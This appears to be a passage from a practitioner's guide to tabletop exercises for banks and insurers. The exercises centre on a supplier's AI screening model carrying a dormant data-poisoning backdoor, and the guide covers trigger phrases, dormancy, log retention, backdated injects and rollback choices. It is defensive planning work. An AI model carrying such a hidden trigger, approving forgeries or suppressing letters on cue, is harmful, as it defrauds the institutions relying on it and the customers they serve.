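| JCDC, June 2024 | An email filter fails, and attackers use AI for phishing | Yes, through poisoned data |
| JCDC, September 2024 | An AI security incident in the financial sector | Scenario not posted as of September 2025 |
| FS-ISAC, October 2024 | Attackers use deepfakes and trading algorithms | None described |
| ANSSI, February 2025 | An office assistant and a surveillance system fail | Yes, through poisoned data |
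| RAND, later | Criminals misuse a frontier model | None described |

This set is small, and private companies may run exercises that they never publish. The two relevant scenarios establish that attackers had tampered with the data, then concentrate on the response. That leaves very little to copy for organisers who want players to spend most of the day reconstructing a model's past.

### The G7 plan for banks

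In mid-October 2026, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok and agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI cyberattacks. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, told reporters that ministers had approved a proposal for exercises on "frontier AI" that their deputies had been discussing. According to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*, the G7's finance authorities will develop the simulations and use the results to test existing protocols and revise their manuals. A Japanese official said private financial institutions could take part, depending on the scenario.

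On 17 April 2024, the G7's cyber specialists ran an exercise for 23 financial authorities, including finance ministries, central banks and supervisors. Some private companies also took part. The scenario assumed a large-scale cyberattack on financial institutions and market infrastructure in all seven countries (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2024). The exercise aimed to improve communication and coordination between authorities. The group's account does not mention AI.

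It is not yet clear whether the new exercises will include a compromised model. Katayama and the Japanese official spoke only of attacks that use AI. *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, relays a Financial Times report in which a person familiar with the discussions listed two possible scenarios: attackers use AI to strengthen a cyberattack, or they attack infrastructure connected with AI. The second might include a poisoned model at a shared supplier, but it might also include an attack on a data centre that only puts the model out of service. Organisers should not cite the G7 plan as official support for a backdoor exercise until the authorities publish a scenario.

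The concerns behind the plan suggest a different kind of attack. LB.ua reports a warning from the International Monetary Fund that attackers are exploiting newly found vulnerabilities sooner. In 2026 they exploited more than 70 per cent of these vulnerabilities by the day of publication, compared with about 20 per cent in 2018. An exercise based on that warning would test whether banks can respond within hours, and a backdoor that stays dormant for fifteen months would fit poorly in it.

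I think the G7 authorities should include one anyway, because they could practise comparing reports from many banks, which a single bank cannot do. In the bank example, discovery depends on two banks happening to compare their bad loans. A supervisor who receives fraud reports from all forty banks could look for a common supplier much earlier, if the banks report the losses as possible model failures and the supervisor records which model each bank uses.

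## Where should the scenario clock start?

Once organisers have written a hidden timeline, they must choose when play begins. CISA and ANSSI both started their clocks at or just before the first visible sign. The bank exercise could also start when the attackers tamper with the model, when the first forged file gets through, or when somebody recognises the compromise. A later start leaves fewer decisions that can change the outcome, but more time for each.

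### Four possible starting points

If the clock starts in February 2024, when the attackers tamper with the training, the banks have not yet received the model. Their players know only that a supplier is offering a screening product. They can still decide whether to buy it, what security evidence to ask for, how long to keep records and whether to retain staff who can screen files by hand. This start suits an exercise on purchasing or preparation. It cannot test the banks' crisis response, because they do not yet have a crisis. If the control team reveals the tampering, the players will refuse the product. The supplier's staff have more to do, since the intruders may have left traces in its systems.

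If the clock starts at the first activation, in August 2025, the players have no reason to worry yet. Each bank accepts four forged files that month, among perhaps 10,000. The players have only routine decisions to make, such as how many approved files to recheck. A bank that rechecks 1 per cent at random has about a 4 per cent chance of picking any of August's forgeries, and about a 15 per cent chance of picking any of the sixteen it accepts by December, so players in a realistic exercise would usually find nothing. Staff working through mock records could test these checks, but a tabletop hardly can, because a facilitator who mentions one file out of 10,000 reveals that it is suspect. This start works better for a conspicuous backdoor, whose first activation is also the first visible sign.

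The October query is an anomaly with several possible ordinary explanations. Players can decide whether to report it, question the supplier, call other banks or limit the model's use while they investigate. If they instead receive an outside warning, perhaps from a researcher, they face the same decisions and must also decide whether to believe it. Both versions test recognition and escalation, but they test recovery only if the control team later moves the clock forward. At a realistic pace, the players would spend the afternoon waiting for the supplier's engineers.

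If the clock starts at confirmed discovery, in December, the players know that the model has a backdoor and what the trigger phrase is, but not when the compromise began or how many files it affected. They have to decide whether to switch the model off, whom to tell, which loans to recheck and what to use instead. Starting here tests response and recovery, but not whether anyone would have noticed the problem.

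The starting date also affects which evidence players have. A bank that keeps 90 days of logs still has its August records in mid-October but has lost them by mid-December. Players can therefore preserve those records by suspending routine log deletion if the exercise starts in mid-October, but not if it starts in mid-December.

### The case for starting at discovery

Most real victims of a shared compromise start responding only when someone else discloses it. Nearly all of SolarWinds' customers first heard of the attack when it became public, and then had to investigate the preceding months. In the bank example, two banks find the phrase and the other thirty-eight learn of it from somebody else.

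Starting at discovery also saves time. In its 2026 exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, RAND put fifteen to twenty senior officials in each country in the role of Cabinet members. The officials had no agreed thresholds for calling an AI incident a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. An organiser who wants to rehearse business continuity could lose much of a three-hour tabletop this way. But the debate exposed a real weakness, and participants made agreeing thresholds in advance one of their priorities, so the time is well spent if recognition is one of the exercise's objectives.

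Supervisors also have reason to start the clock late because they want firms to face the same conditions. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a Bank of England test in which attackers with an insider's help redirect retail payments by changing payee details at two firms. The scenario begins with the attack already detected and confirmed, outside business hours. The test assumed that the disruption had occurred and did not examine the controls meant to prevent or detect it.

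Detection is tested separately. The Bank of England (2023) publishes findings from CBEST, a programme of penetration tests in which specialists attack a firm's systems, sometimes from the position of a malicious insider or a compromised supplier. This separation makes sense for ordinary intrusions but helps much less with a model backdoor, because the forgers never enter a bank's network. A bank could perform perfectly in a penetration test and still dismiss the October query.

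### The case against

Players who start at discovery are told that there is a compromise, which nobody in the bank example worked out for four months. The Bank of England's 2022 test shows how easily an organiser can leave out detection. One of its two objectives was to explore how quickly firms could identify the nature of the disruption, yet the scenario began after the attack had been confirmed. Firms could still work out which payments the attackers had changed, but they did not have to detect the attack.

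A late start can also decide the result of a stress test before play begins. By December each bank has already failed, because its losses exceed its tolerance. Starting in October gives the players about a month to stop the fraud. Organisers who prefer to start in December should score something the players can still affect, such as how long each bank takes to stop relying on the model or the share of bad loans it finds.

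Starting in October only partly solves the problem. Staff who have set aside an afternoon for a cyber exercise will suspect an attack as soon as anyone mentions an odd approval, so the October email would test whether they can guess what the organisers intend.

### Making recognition a fair test

False leads make guessing harder. The control team could give players eight odd outputs, only one of them caused by the backdoor. The others might come from badly scanned pages or from unusual but honest accounts. Each investigation should use up something, such as half a day of an analyst's time, or the players will investigate all eight. The control team also needs a true explanation for every false lead, so that a careful player can rule it out. But false leads take up playing time, and too many would turn the exercise into the kind of trap ANSSI warns against.

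If several groups play at once, organisers can give some of them a scenario with no attack. Suppose eight groups receive the same October email, and for four of them the cause is an ordinary fault. If all eight report a suspected compromise, the organisers have learned what people expect from a cyber exercise but very little about their judgement. The groups with an ordinary fault could move on to a different crisis after the first hour, so that they still get a useful afternoon.

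Another option is to open with a mundane incident that would need a decision even without the compromise. The bank might be running out of storage, or the supplier might announce that it will withdraw an old version of the model. The players decide what to delete or when to update, and the loan officer's query is one of several papers in front of them. When the compromise emerges later, they have to deal with the consequences of their earlier choices. This seems the best option for most banks, because real warnings also arrive during ordinary business. It is fair only if the players had a reasonable alternative, such as paying for more storage instead of deleting the logs.

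Organisers can also hold an early round without disclosing its purpose. A few weeks before the main exercise, staff might attend what looks like a routine rehearsal of model monitoring, with the October query among its materials. They should know that the materials are fictional, and a senior manager should approve the plan, otherwise someone may report the fictional fraud to a regulator. Staff have to attend twice, however, and the method probably works only once with the same people.

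The Bank of England used a simpler approach in 2024. Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025), in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, describe three versions of an attack on the data used to settle financial transactions. In the first, firms only suspected an attack; in the second, they had confirmed it; and in the third, it lasted longer. Mackinnon and Benjamin recommend such variations to see how responses change without rerunning a whole test. They also note that confirmation may make firms more likely to disconnect from one another, which makes resuming services slower and harder.

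The banks could copy this by asking the same players whether they would keep the model running when they suspect a fault, when they suspect an attack, and when they are sure it is an attack. The answers would show how certain players want to be before acting, but not whether they could recognise an attack unaided, since firms knew what to suspect even in the mildest version of the Bank's test.

### Covering months in hours

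The simplest device is a time jump, in which the control team announces a new date and says what has happened since the last one. A three-hour tabletop might spend 50 minutes in October 2025, 70 minutes in December and 40 minutes in February 2026, when the bank has to decide how to screen loans permanently. That leaves 20 minutes for a debrief.

Time jumps go wrong when they erase the players' decisions. Suppose a group reports the October query to the supplier. The control team can reply that the supplier looked and found no fault, as SolarWinds' engineers did in 2020. That preserves the December discovery, but the group should still benefit from its actions. If it saved its logs, it should have the August records in December. If it increased manual checks, it should have lost less money. If it persuades another bank to compare bad loans in October, the control team should let the two find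 the phrase and give the group more time for recovery. The control team therefore needs to prepare at least two versions of the December briefing.

A pre-exercise move lets organisers run the early part of the scenario on a different day from the main exercise. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) runs GridEx, an exercise for the electricity industry, every two years. Some GridEx exercises have included a preliminary phase called Move 0, in which organisations receive early signs of an attack before the main play. The main exercise is already long. The American Public Power Association (2025) reports that GridEx VIII ran on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a tabletop the next day, and that more than 370 organisations took part, 48 per cent more than in 2023. The American Public Power Association (2026) summarises NERC's lessons-learned report, which covers both the play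 spread across organisations and the executives' tabletop.

For the banks, a Move 0 could send the October query to the staff who would really receive it and give them a week to deal with it alongside their normal work. The executives would then start in December with whatever their staff had found and saved. This is more realistic than asking executives to imagine how a loan officer would behave. But the staff in a Move 0 know that an exercise is coming, so organisers still need false leads or a mundane opening to test whether they recognise the problem.

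RAND's "Day After" method starts with the crisis and then goes back to earlier decisions. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes how RAND used it to study nuclear proliferation for the US Air Force. Teams of 6 to 12 people acted as advisers to the US president. They first considered "The Day Of", a critical change in the nuclear situation, then moved forward to "The Day After", when somebody had used nuclear weapons. Finally they went back to "The Day Before", months or years earlier, and discussed policies that might prevent the crisis or reduce its effects. Each step ended with a decision memo to the president.

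Across four scenarios, 239 people filled 345 places, many of them playing more than once. The crises centred on the use of nuclear weapons, but many participants concluded that policy should focus on preventing such crises. Millot and colleagues had considered a two-sided game, with one group playing a new nuclear power, but rejected it because individual games might develop too differently to compare and because running them would distract the researchers from watching the players. The same reasoning supports a fixed attack history in the bank exercise, especially if organisers want to compare several banks.

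RAND later used the method for cyberattacks, as its *Strategic Information Warfare* explains. Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996) describes exercises held between January and June 1995 for senior national security officials and executives from telecommunications and computer companies. In the scenario, cash machines at the two largest bank chains in Georgia malfunction and the banks' networks shut down. CNN then reports suspicions that Iran is employing computer experts to attack Western economies, and later loses its satellite signal.

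More recent versions concern AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of "Day After" exercises about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. One of the participants' priorities was a detailed response plan written before the crisis, which is the sort of decision that belongs in a "Day Before" round. RAND's 2026 European exercises have the same name, but RAND's summary describes two turns and no return to earlier decisions. Organisers who want participants to revisit earlier decisions should therefore plan for this explicitly.

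In the nuclear study, the "Day Before" was the real present, so participants discussed policies the government could still adopt. The bank scenario could do the same if organisers moved its dates three years later. Attackers would then tamper with the model in February 2027, the supplier would release it in May, and the tampering would be discovered in December 2028. Players at an exercise in late 2026 could handle the discovery, deal with its consequences two months later, then return to the present to decide what to demand from suppliers.

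Hindsight is the main weakness of this last step. Players who have just learned the trigger phrase will want to search for it. The control team should ask for measures that would help even without knowing this particular trigger, and give the players a fixed budget so that they have to choose among the measures.

### When the last good version is old

After an ordinary failure, engineers usually restore the most recent backup because it loses the least work. That fails if the compromise is older than the backup. Suppose the banks' supplier has updated the model every three months since May 2024, building each update on the previous version. By December 2025 it has issued six updates, and all seven versions may contain the backdoor. If they do, restoring last week's version, or last year's, puts the backdoor back into service.

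The extended timeline, in which attackers enter the supplier's systems in January 2023, makes the choice harder still.

| Possible replacement | Reason to trust it | What the banks would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's backup | None, because it holds the same model | Nothing, so it will be the first suggestion |
| The first release, from May 2024 | None, because the tampering came earlier | Six updates |
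| The supplier's saved copy from January 2024 | It predates the tampering, although the attackers were already inside | Time, while the supplier completes the training again |
| The supplier's previous product, from December 2022 | It predates the break-in | Three years of new functions and security fixes |
| The screening software each bank used before May 2024 | A different company made it | Knowledge of recent frauds, and possibly a valid licence |

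An older version may not read newer document formats or apply rules introduced since its release. It may also depend on old supporting software with security flaws that attackers know about. A bank that returns to an older version to remove a backdoor could therefore make an ordinary break-in easier. Players will ask which versions the supplier keeps and how long each would take to restore, so the control team should get the answers from the supplier's engineers in advance.

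Reverting to an older version can cost more than the attack. Suppose a bank receives 100 ordinary forgeries a month, of which the current model misses two and the clean older one misses eight. At €250,000 each, the six extra misses would cost €1.5 million a month, more than the €1 million a month the bank was losing through the backdoor. Some players will then suggest keeping the current model and blocking the known phrase. That is a serious option on these figures, but the players would have to weigh the saving against the risk that another phrase also activates the backdoor.

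An exercise can test whether players reconsider a decision by having the supplier revise the start date of the compromise. If the supplier first says it began in February 2024, the January 2024 copy looks clean, and a group may reasonably choose it. An hour later, the supplier says that attackers had been in its systems since January 2023. They might have altered saved copies too, so the group has to decide whether its choice is still sound. Starting the clock at discovery can test this well, provided the control team does not reveal the true start date at the beginning.

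Replacing the model also leaves its past decisions in place. A bank that screens 10,000 files a month has put about 190,000 through the model in the nineteen months since release. If the players know the phrase, they can search stored files for it. If they don't, or if they fear a second trigger, they would have to recheck every file by hand. At 20 minutes a file, that would take about 63,000 hours, or 37 people working for a year. Players can't finish that during an exercise, but they can decide which loans to recheck first and what to tell the auditors about the rest.

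### What the central banks assumed about recovery

The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) have published the findings of three cyber stress tests. All three concern damaged data, so the comparison with a compromised model is indirect.

In the Bank's 2022 test, recovery depended on clean data. Breeden and Mackinnon expect much of it to come from financial market infrastructure firms, which run the systems that carry payments between banks. They advise banks to practise receiving that data, to find other reliable sources and to build tools in advance for reconciling records. This works for payments because more than one organisation has a record of each transaction. No other organisation is likely to hold an independent clean copy of the supplier's model, so an exercise designer should not assume a partner can provide one.

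The 2022 test also supported a change in policy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had set a tolerance under which the financial system should be able to make payments on the day they are due. After the test, it updated the tolerance to allow for incidents in which rushing to meet that deadline would do more harm than missing it. Rushing could also do harm at the banks, where managers who restore a compromised model to clear a backlog of loan applications could start approving forgeries again.

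In the 2024 test, some firms chose to process no transactions during the disruption, partly because processing any would make their records harder to reconcile. Others thought that UK rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from prioritising some customers. The Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces those rules, replied that prioritising payments to protect financial stability was unlikely to break them. A bank that has switched off its screening model faces a similar problem when staff can check only some of the day's files, so organisers should ask players how they would choose which files to check.

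Mackinnon and Benjamin also report that when firms disconnect during an attack, getting outside assurance that it is safe to reconnect might take longer than their tolerances allow. With a model backdoor, no amount of time would provide complete assurance, so players must settle for weaker evidence and say who has the authority to accept it. Mackinnon and Benjamin advise that a test may have to assume the first backup fails if it is to produce useful results. The bank scenario includes this assumption.

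The ECB (2024) ran a larger test, giving 109 banks a scenario in which every preventive measure had failed and an attack had severely affected the databases of each bank's core systems. All the banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. Supervisors visited 28 of them, which also had to actually recover their IT systems and prove that the recovery had worked. Banks had to show, among other things, that they could restore backed-up data and coordinate with important suppliers.

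The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024), it told banks to work on business continuity, strengthen their backups and look more closely at outside providers. A real recovery is much better evidence than a discussion of one, but the ECB's announcement gives no start date for the attack and no minimum age for the backups. Successfully restoring last night's copy would be little evidence that a bank could recover from a compromise that began nineteen months earlier.

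| | Bank of England, 2022 | Bank of England, 2024 | ECB, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Confirmed attack | Suspected or confirmed attack, with a longer version | Attack has already damaged databases |
| Format | Voluntary desktop exercise | Voluntary, with data from firms and workshops | Questionnaire for 109 banks, with real recovery tests at 28 |
| Basis for recovery | Clean data from infrastructure firms and other sources | Backup data, workarounds and assurance before reconnecting | Banks' own backups and help from suppliers |
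| Finding most relevant to a backdoor | Fast recovery can do more harm than delay | Assurance may take longer than the tolerance allows | Backups and oversight of suppliers need work |

Tests with these limits may still improve security. *Disciplining digital risk*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, used confidential data on 109 large euro area banks from 2019 to 2024. It found that the announcement of the ECB's test raised cyber security investment by around 45 per cent. The ECB also saw a surge in reported cyber incidents in this period, so some of that spending might have happened anyway. More spending does not show that a bank would recognise a bad loan approval as an attack.

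The Bank of England has since renamed its tests, and its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page says the 2026 test covers disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties, with findings due in summer 2027. The Bank plans to involve organisations it does not regulate as observers and advisers. A model supplier could usefully take that role in a later test, because the banks would need its engineers to tell them which older versions of the model still exist.

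### Choosing a start for each objective

If a bank has three hours for the exercise, the best choice is probably to open with routine events in October and then jump to December. This tests recognition and still leaves about two hours for response and recovery. With only an hour or two, organisers should start at discovery and state in their report that they did not test recognition.

| Objective | Start the clock at | How to run it | What remains untested |
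|---|---|---|---|
| Set contract terms and rules for keeping records | The original compromise, or just before it | A "Day Before" round after a crisis round | Recognition |
| Find out whether routine checks catch bad approvals | The first activation | Staff check mock files over several days | Executives' crisis decisions |
| Recognise and report a possible compromise | An ambiguous anomaly | A mundane opening with false leads, and an ordinary fault for some groups | Recovery, unless there is a time jump |
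| Decide how far to trust an outside warning | The warning, before anyone confirms it | Ask the same questions again after confirmation | Whether staff would notice the problem unaided |
| Coordinate switching off the model and informing customers | Confirmed discovery | One continuous session | Recognition |
| Replace a model when every recent version is suspect | Confirmed discovery, with the start date unknown | Move the estimated start date back during play | Recognition |
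| Compare losses with a tolerance | An ambiguous anomaly | Jump to discovery, with losses that depend on the players' choices | Prevention at the supplier |

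## How are backdated injects and activations written?

After choosing when the scenario clock starts, organisers have to write the documents players will find from before that date. In *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology*, a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues (2026) recommend telling players about the "state of the world" before play, such as a system that has been behaving erratically. They expect this background to cover days or weeks. A dormant backdoor scenario needs more than a year of background, and most of the records from that period will be gone.

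The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the hidden timeline.
2. List the traces that each event would leave.
3. Note who holds each trace and when it expires.
4. Decide what players see without asking and what they must request.
5. Prepare the control team's answers, including answers about records that no longer exist.
6. Check every date and version number.

The manuals recommend a dated list of events, an expected reaction to each inject and spare injects in case players miss a step. I added the expiry dates, the log arithmetic and the methods for scheduling activations.

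The documents for the earlier fifty-firm example need a setting, so suppose the firms are insurers and the shared model reads 20,000 letters a day at each of them to decide which need a reply. Attackers planted a backdoor that makes the model mark a letter "no reply needed" if it quotes a clause from an old industry-standard policy. They meant to use it later to stop letters of their choosing from being answered, but ordinary customers occasionally quote the clause by chance. On the earlier figures, these chance quotations cause about 50 activations in the 500 days between release and discovery.

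### Writing the timeline and its traces

The hidden timeline should include the attackers' motive, because the control team may need it to answer questions consistently. The *Controller/Evaluator Handbook*, a US template, has an appendix where planners can record the timeline as the scenario's "ground truth" for controllers and evaluators.

The players here all work for one insurer, and the control team plays the supplier and the other 49 insurers. The insurers keep the model's record of each letter for 180 days.

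| Date | Event | Trace | Holder | Last day available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2025 | Attackers poison the training data | Changed file in a backup | Supplier | No expiry |
| 2 June 2025 | Supplier releases version 1.0 | Release note | All fifty insurers | No expiry |
| 12 June 2025 | First activation, at another insurer | Model's record | That insurer | 9 December 2025 |
| 6 November 2025 | Activation at the players' insurer, on version 1.1 | Model's record | IT department | 5 May 2026 |
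| 24 November 2025 | The customer complains that nobody replied | Complaint, with a copy of her letter | Complaints team | November 2031 |
| 16 April 2026 | Second activation at the players' insurer, on version 1.2 | Model's record | IT department | 13 October 2026 |
| 3 August 2026 | Activation at a second insurer, on version 1.3 | Model's record | That insurer | 30 January 2027 |
| 15 October 2026 | Supplier recognises the compromise | Notice to customers | All fifty insurers | No expiry |

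Dormancy is 83 days, and the dwell time is 500 days from release or 573 from planting. The players' insurer has two activations, which is more than the average of one, but about a quarter of the fifty would have at least two.

One event can leave several traces that last different lengths of time. The IT department deleted the model's record of the November letter in May 2026, but the complaints team still has the letter itself. Writers who think only of system logs would wrongly tell players that nothing survives from 2025. The organisation's records manager can supply the real retention periods.

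### What 180 days of logs still hold

Fifty activations in 500 days is an average of one every ten days across all the insurers. Logs that go back 180 days therefore cover about 18 activations, and the records of the other 32 or so are gone.

If every insurer handles the same number of letters, each activation has a 1 in 50 chance of happening at any given insurer. The chance that an insurer has none of the 18 activations is (49/50)^18, or about 70 per cent, so about 15 of the fifty would have at least one. A typical result would be twelve insurers with one activation each and three with two.

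| Log retention window | Activations on record | Insurers holding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 9 | About 8 |
| 180 days | 18 | About 15 |
| 365 days | 36 or 37 | About 26 |
| 500 days or more | 50 | About 32 |

These are averages. With a window of 180 days, chance alone could leave anywhere from about 10 to 27 activations on record.

The last row shows that about 32 insurers had an activation at some point, so about 17 of them no longer have a record of one. The other 18 insurers never had an activation. The 35 insurers that search their logs and find nothing cannot tell which group they are in. An exercise should not reward a player for claiming that a clean search proves the company was unaffected.

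An insurer working alone also has only about a 5 per cent chance of holding two or more of these records, which would let staff notice the clause that the letters share. The chance rises to about 55 per cent if five insurers pool their records, and to about 90 per cent if ten do.

But the insurers also need to know what to look for. Lucas's *Thoughts*, a set of comments on the JCDC tabletop, argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem and recommends asking which data each party lacks. Suppose staff noticed one activation in ten. The insurers then have about five relevant complaints between them, among thousands about ordinary sorting errors, so asking whether anyone has seen anything odd will produce very little. If the players ask the others to search for letters that quote the clause and were marked "no reply needed", about 15 insurers will find one. Organisers who want to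 test sharing should record what the players asked for as well as whom they called.

Pooled records also help players estimate what they have lost. If the rate was constant, 18 activations in 180 days suggest about 50 in 500 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 30 to 79. An insurer with a single record could only estimate that its own total was between one and about 15.

### What players see and what they must request

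Players should automatically receive any information that would reach their desks during the scenario or that they would already know. They should have to request any document that someone in their job would have to search for. For example, the complaints manager can be told that a complaints archive exists but has to decide to look in it.

Giving players different information according to their jobs conflicts with a standard rule in HSEEP's *Situation Manual* (2020), a template for briefing players, that everyone will receive information at the same time. Organisers should replace that sentence with one explaining that players will receive what their own job would give them and can request more. Otherwise players may reasonably assume that the briefing pack contains everything.

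They also need a way to reach people outside the room. At Cyber Europe 2026, an EU-wide exercise, players could contact outside teams through an address book sent with the first inject, according to the *CE26 Player Guide*. The insurers' version should list all 49 other insurers, because players who saw only one listed would know whom to call.

The control team needs an answer to each likely request and a delay before giving it. A search of complaints might take ten minutes of play, while the supplier's engineers might reply the next day in the scenario. Controllers should distinguish "no record exists" from "nobody has checked yet". A technical player may also ask to rerun the April letter with one paragraph removed at a time. This is a good way to find the trigger, so controllers should know that the model's decision changes only when the trigger clause is removed. If a question has no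 prepared answer, one person should decide the answer, add it to the hidden timeline and tell the other controllers.

Writing the expected reaction beside each inject also helps the control team prepare to adapt the scenario if players react very differently, according to ANSSI's *Organiser un exercice de gestion de crise cyber* (2020). The guide allows organisers to send an introductory message the day before the exercise, and that would be a good time to distribute the release notes.

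### Dating an inject and avoiding hindsight

A backdated inject needs three dates and a limit on what its author could know. In the November case, the model misfiled the letter on 6 November 2025, the complaints team recorded the problem on 24 November, and a player reads about it on 12 October 2026. On 24 November the team knew that one letter had gone unanswered, but did not know about the backdoor or the later letters.

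ANSSI gives each inject a scenario time and a real time, which are enough when players learn of events as they happen. For backdated injects, the events list needs extra columns for when the event happened and when somebody recorded it.

Hindsight usually gets in through the wording. A poor version of the November inject would be:

> On 6 November 2025, a letter containing the trigger phrase activates the backdoor at your company for the first time. Staff miss the warning and close the complaint as an ordinary error.

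Nobody could have written this in 2025. It names the backdoor and announces that there is a phrase to find. "For the first time" also reveals that there will be another activation, and "wrongly" tells players what to think of the decision. An improved version contains only what the complaints team knew:

> Complaint 25-3316, opened 24 November 2025. Mrs Doyle wrote on 6 November about water damage to her kitchen and had heard nothing. The system had marked her letter "no reply needed". The claims team has now replied. Cause: sorting error. Closed 1 December 2025. Copy of letter attached.

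The clause appears on the second page of Mrs Doyle's letter, among the details of her kitchen.

Published exercises also give away conclusions. In a supply-chain scenario that CISA (2024) wrote for IT companies, an employee downloads an application from an official vendor's site on Day 12. That entry is neutral, but the overview at the front of the manual has already disclosed that the application is infected. One of ANSSI's airport injects reports that security staff now understand how the attacker exploited the cameras, because they saw people "waving mysterious symbols". Players could have drawn that conclusion themselves if the inject had only described the recording.

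Players can infer as much from the choice of documents as from the wording. If Mrs Doyle's complaint is the only one in the archive, they will know it matters. Suppose one letter in 100,000 leads to a complaint about a missing reply. The insurer would receive one such complaint every five days, or about 100 in the period. Writers could list all of them in a spreadsheet, one line each, and write ten out in full.

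### Twelve injects for the fifty-insurer example

Play runs from Monday 12 to Friday 16 October 2026 on the scenario clock, with jumps between days.

| No. | Inject | Event | Recorded | Player receives it | Knowable when recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release notes for versions 1.0 to 1.3 | 2 June 2025 to 13 July 2026 | On each release date | The day before play | Release dates and new features |
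| 2 | IT asks whether to go on deleting model records after 180 days | 12 October 2026 | 12 October 2026 | Monday, 9:00 | Storage is nearly full, and more would cost money |
| 3 | A solicitor asks why a client's emailed letter went unanswered, and attaches it | 16 April 2026 | 12 October 2026 | Monday, 9:30 | One letter had no reply |
| 4 | False lead: the post room mentions a scanner that blurred pages | 14 to 17 April 2026 | 17 April 2026 | Monday, 10:00 | Some paper letters were hard to read |
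| 5 | Model's record of the April letter | 16 April 2026 | 16 April 2026 | On request, until Tuesday night unless players stop deletion | Version 1.2 marked an emailed letter "no reply needed" |
| 6 | Old complaint, closed as an ordinary error | 6 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | On request | One letter had no reply |
| 7 | Missing log: no model record of the November letter | 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025, deleted 6 May 2026 | On request | How version 1.1 marked the letter, but nobody checked |
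| 8 | Supplier tests 5,000 letters and finds no fault | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | Tuesday, if players contact the supplier | The test letters produced normal results |
| 9 | A second insurer finds an unanswered letter quoting the same clause | 3 August 2026 | 21 September 2026, as a complaint | Wednesday, if players ask. Otherwise an industry body circulates it that afternoon | One letter had no reply |
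| 10 | Supplier notice: the tampering began with version 1.2, so return to version 1.1 | 21 March 2025, though the supplier believes February 2026 | 15 October 2026 | Thursday, 9:00 | The oldest trace found so far is from February 2026 |
| 11 | Revised start date: every version is affected | 21 March 2025 | 16 October 2026, from an old backup | Friday, 10:00 | The training data had changed before the first release |
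| 12 | Regulator asks how many letters were affected since release | 2 June 2025 to 16 October 2026 | 16 October 2026 | Friday, 11:00 | Surviving records cover only part of the period |

If players answer Monday's storage question by letting routine deletion continue, on Wednesday they lose the model's record of the April letter. They still have the letter because the solicitor attached it.

In inject 8, the supplier truthfully reports a clean test, but the result is almost worthless because 5,000 ordinary letters have about a 0.05 per cent chance of including one that triggers the backdoor. Players who remember this should ask the supplier to test the April letter instead.

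The most important decision comes on Thursday, when the supplier recommends going back to version 1.1. Mrs Doyle's letter went unanswered three months before the supplier released version 1.2 on 9 February 2026, so players who found her complaint have good reason to doubt the supplier's date and refuse version 1.1 until somebody has tested it. Players who accept the advice learn on Friday that they have put another compromised version into service.

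The notice should be realistically useful. Participants in ANSSI's exercise wanted suppliers to inform customers promptly, explain how a fault affects the customers' systems and say who has to fix what. The insurers' notice should therefore name the versions and the letter-sorting function. Its start date can be wrong because the supplier's investigation is incomplete, but a deliberately confusing notice would mostly frustrate the players.

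### Checking dates and borrowed logs

ANSSI printed its Day 6 times out of order, which shows how easily a mistake can reach the final version. Someone other than the writer should check whether the stated model version was in service on the event date, whether the author could have known every fact by the recording date, and whether the holder would still have the document when players ask for it.

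ECSO's *Cyber Exercise Scenario Development* (2024), a white paper from a European industry body, recommends testing injects and the conditions that release them before play. It also suggests matching the technical detail to the objective. An exercise about spotting malicious traffic might need only a traffic generator and one machine to monitor it. For the insurers' tabletop, a folder of letters, complaints and log extracts would be enough. A functional exercise would need searchable logs, with 3.6 million entries for 180 days at 20,000 letters a day.

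Organisers can generate backdated log entries or change the dates on real logs. Generated logs contain no customer details, but they tend to look too regular. Real logs have believable gaps and peaks, but organisers must remove personal information before using them.

Moving a log by a whole number of weeks keeps each entry on the right weekday, so 364 days works better than 365. Holidays can still cause trouble. A quiet log from Easter Monday, 21 April 2025, would move to 20 April 2026, an ordinary working Monday. Writers also have to change version numbers and check that complaint numbers run in order. The file properties of a complaint from November 2025 should not give a creation date of last week. These checks are my own practical inferences, and an organiser should try them on a small set of records before converting millions.

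The US doctrine *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* requires a clear exercise label on all exercise materials, including documents and messages. The rule matters more for backdated records, because a realistic complaint dated 2025 could end up in the insurer's real files. The label should be identical on relevant documents and false leads.

### Scripted, random and player-dependent activations

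In a scripted schedule, the writer chooses the date and place of every activation. In a random one, a computer draws them using the probabilities in the scenario. A player-dependent activation happens only if players make a certain choice, such as leaving the model in service.

| Method | Realism | Fairness | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Often too evenly spaced | Every group has the same evidence | High |
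| Random, drawn afresh for each group | Good gaps and clusters | Some groups have nothing to find | Low |
| Random, drawn once and then fixed | Good gaps and clusters | Same for every group, after a check | High |
| Player-dependent | Good if the players' action would really cause it | Poor if controllers use it as a punishment | Moderate, with written rules |

People who invent dates tend to space them evenly, whereas 50 random activations over 500 days would have a longest gap of about 44 days on average, and two would often fall on the same day. But drawing new dates for each group would be unfair, because about 70 per cent of groups would have no activation in their own insurer's 180 days of logs.

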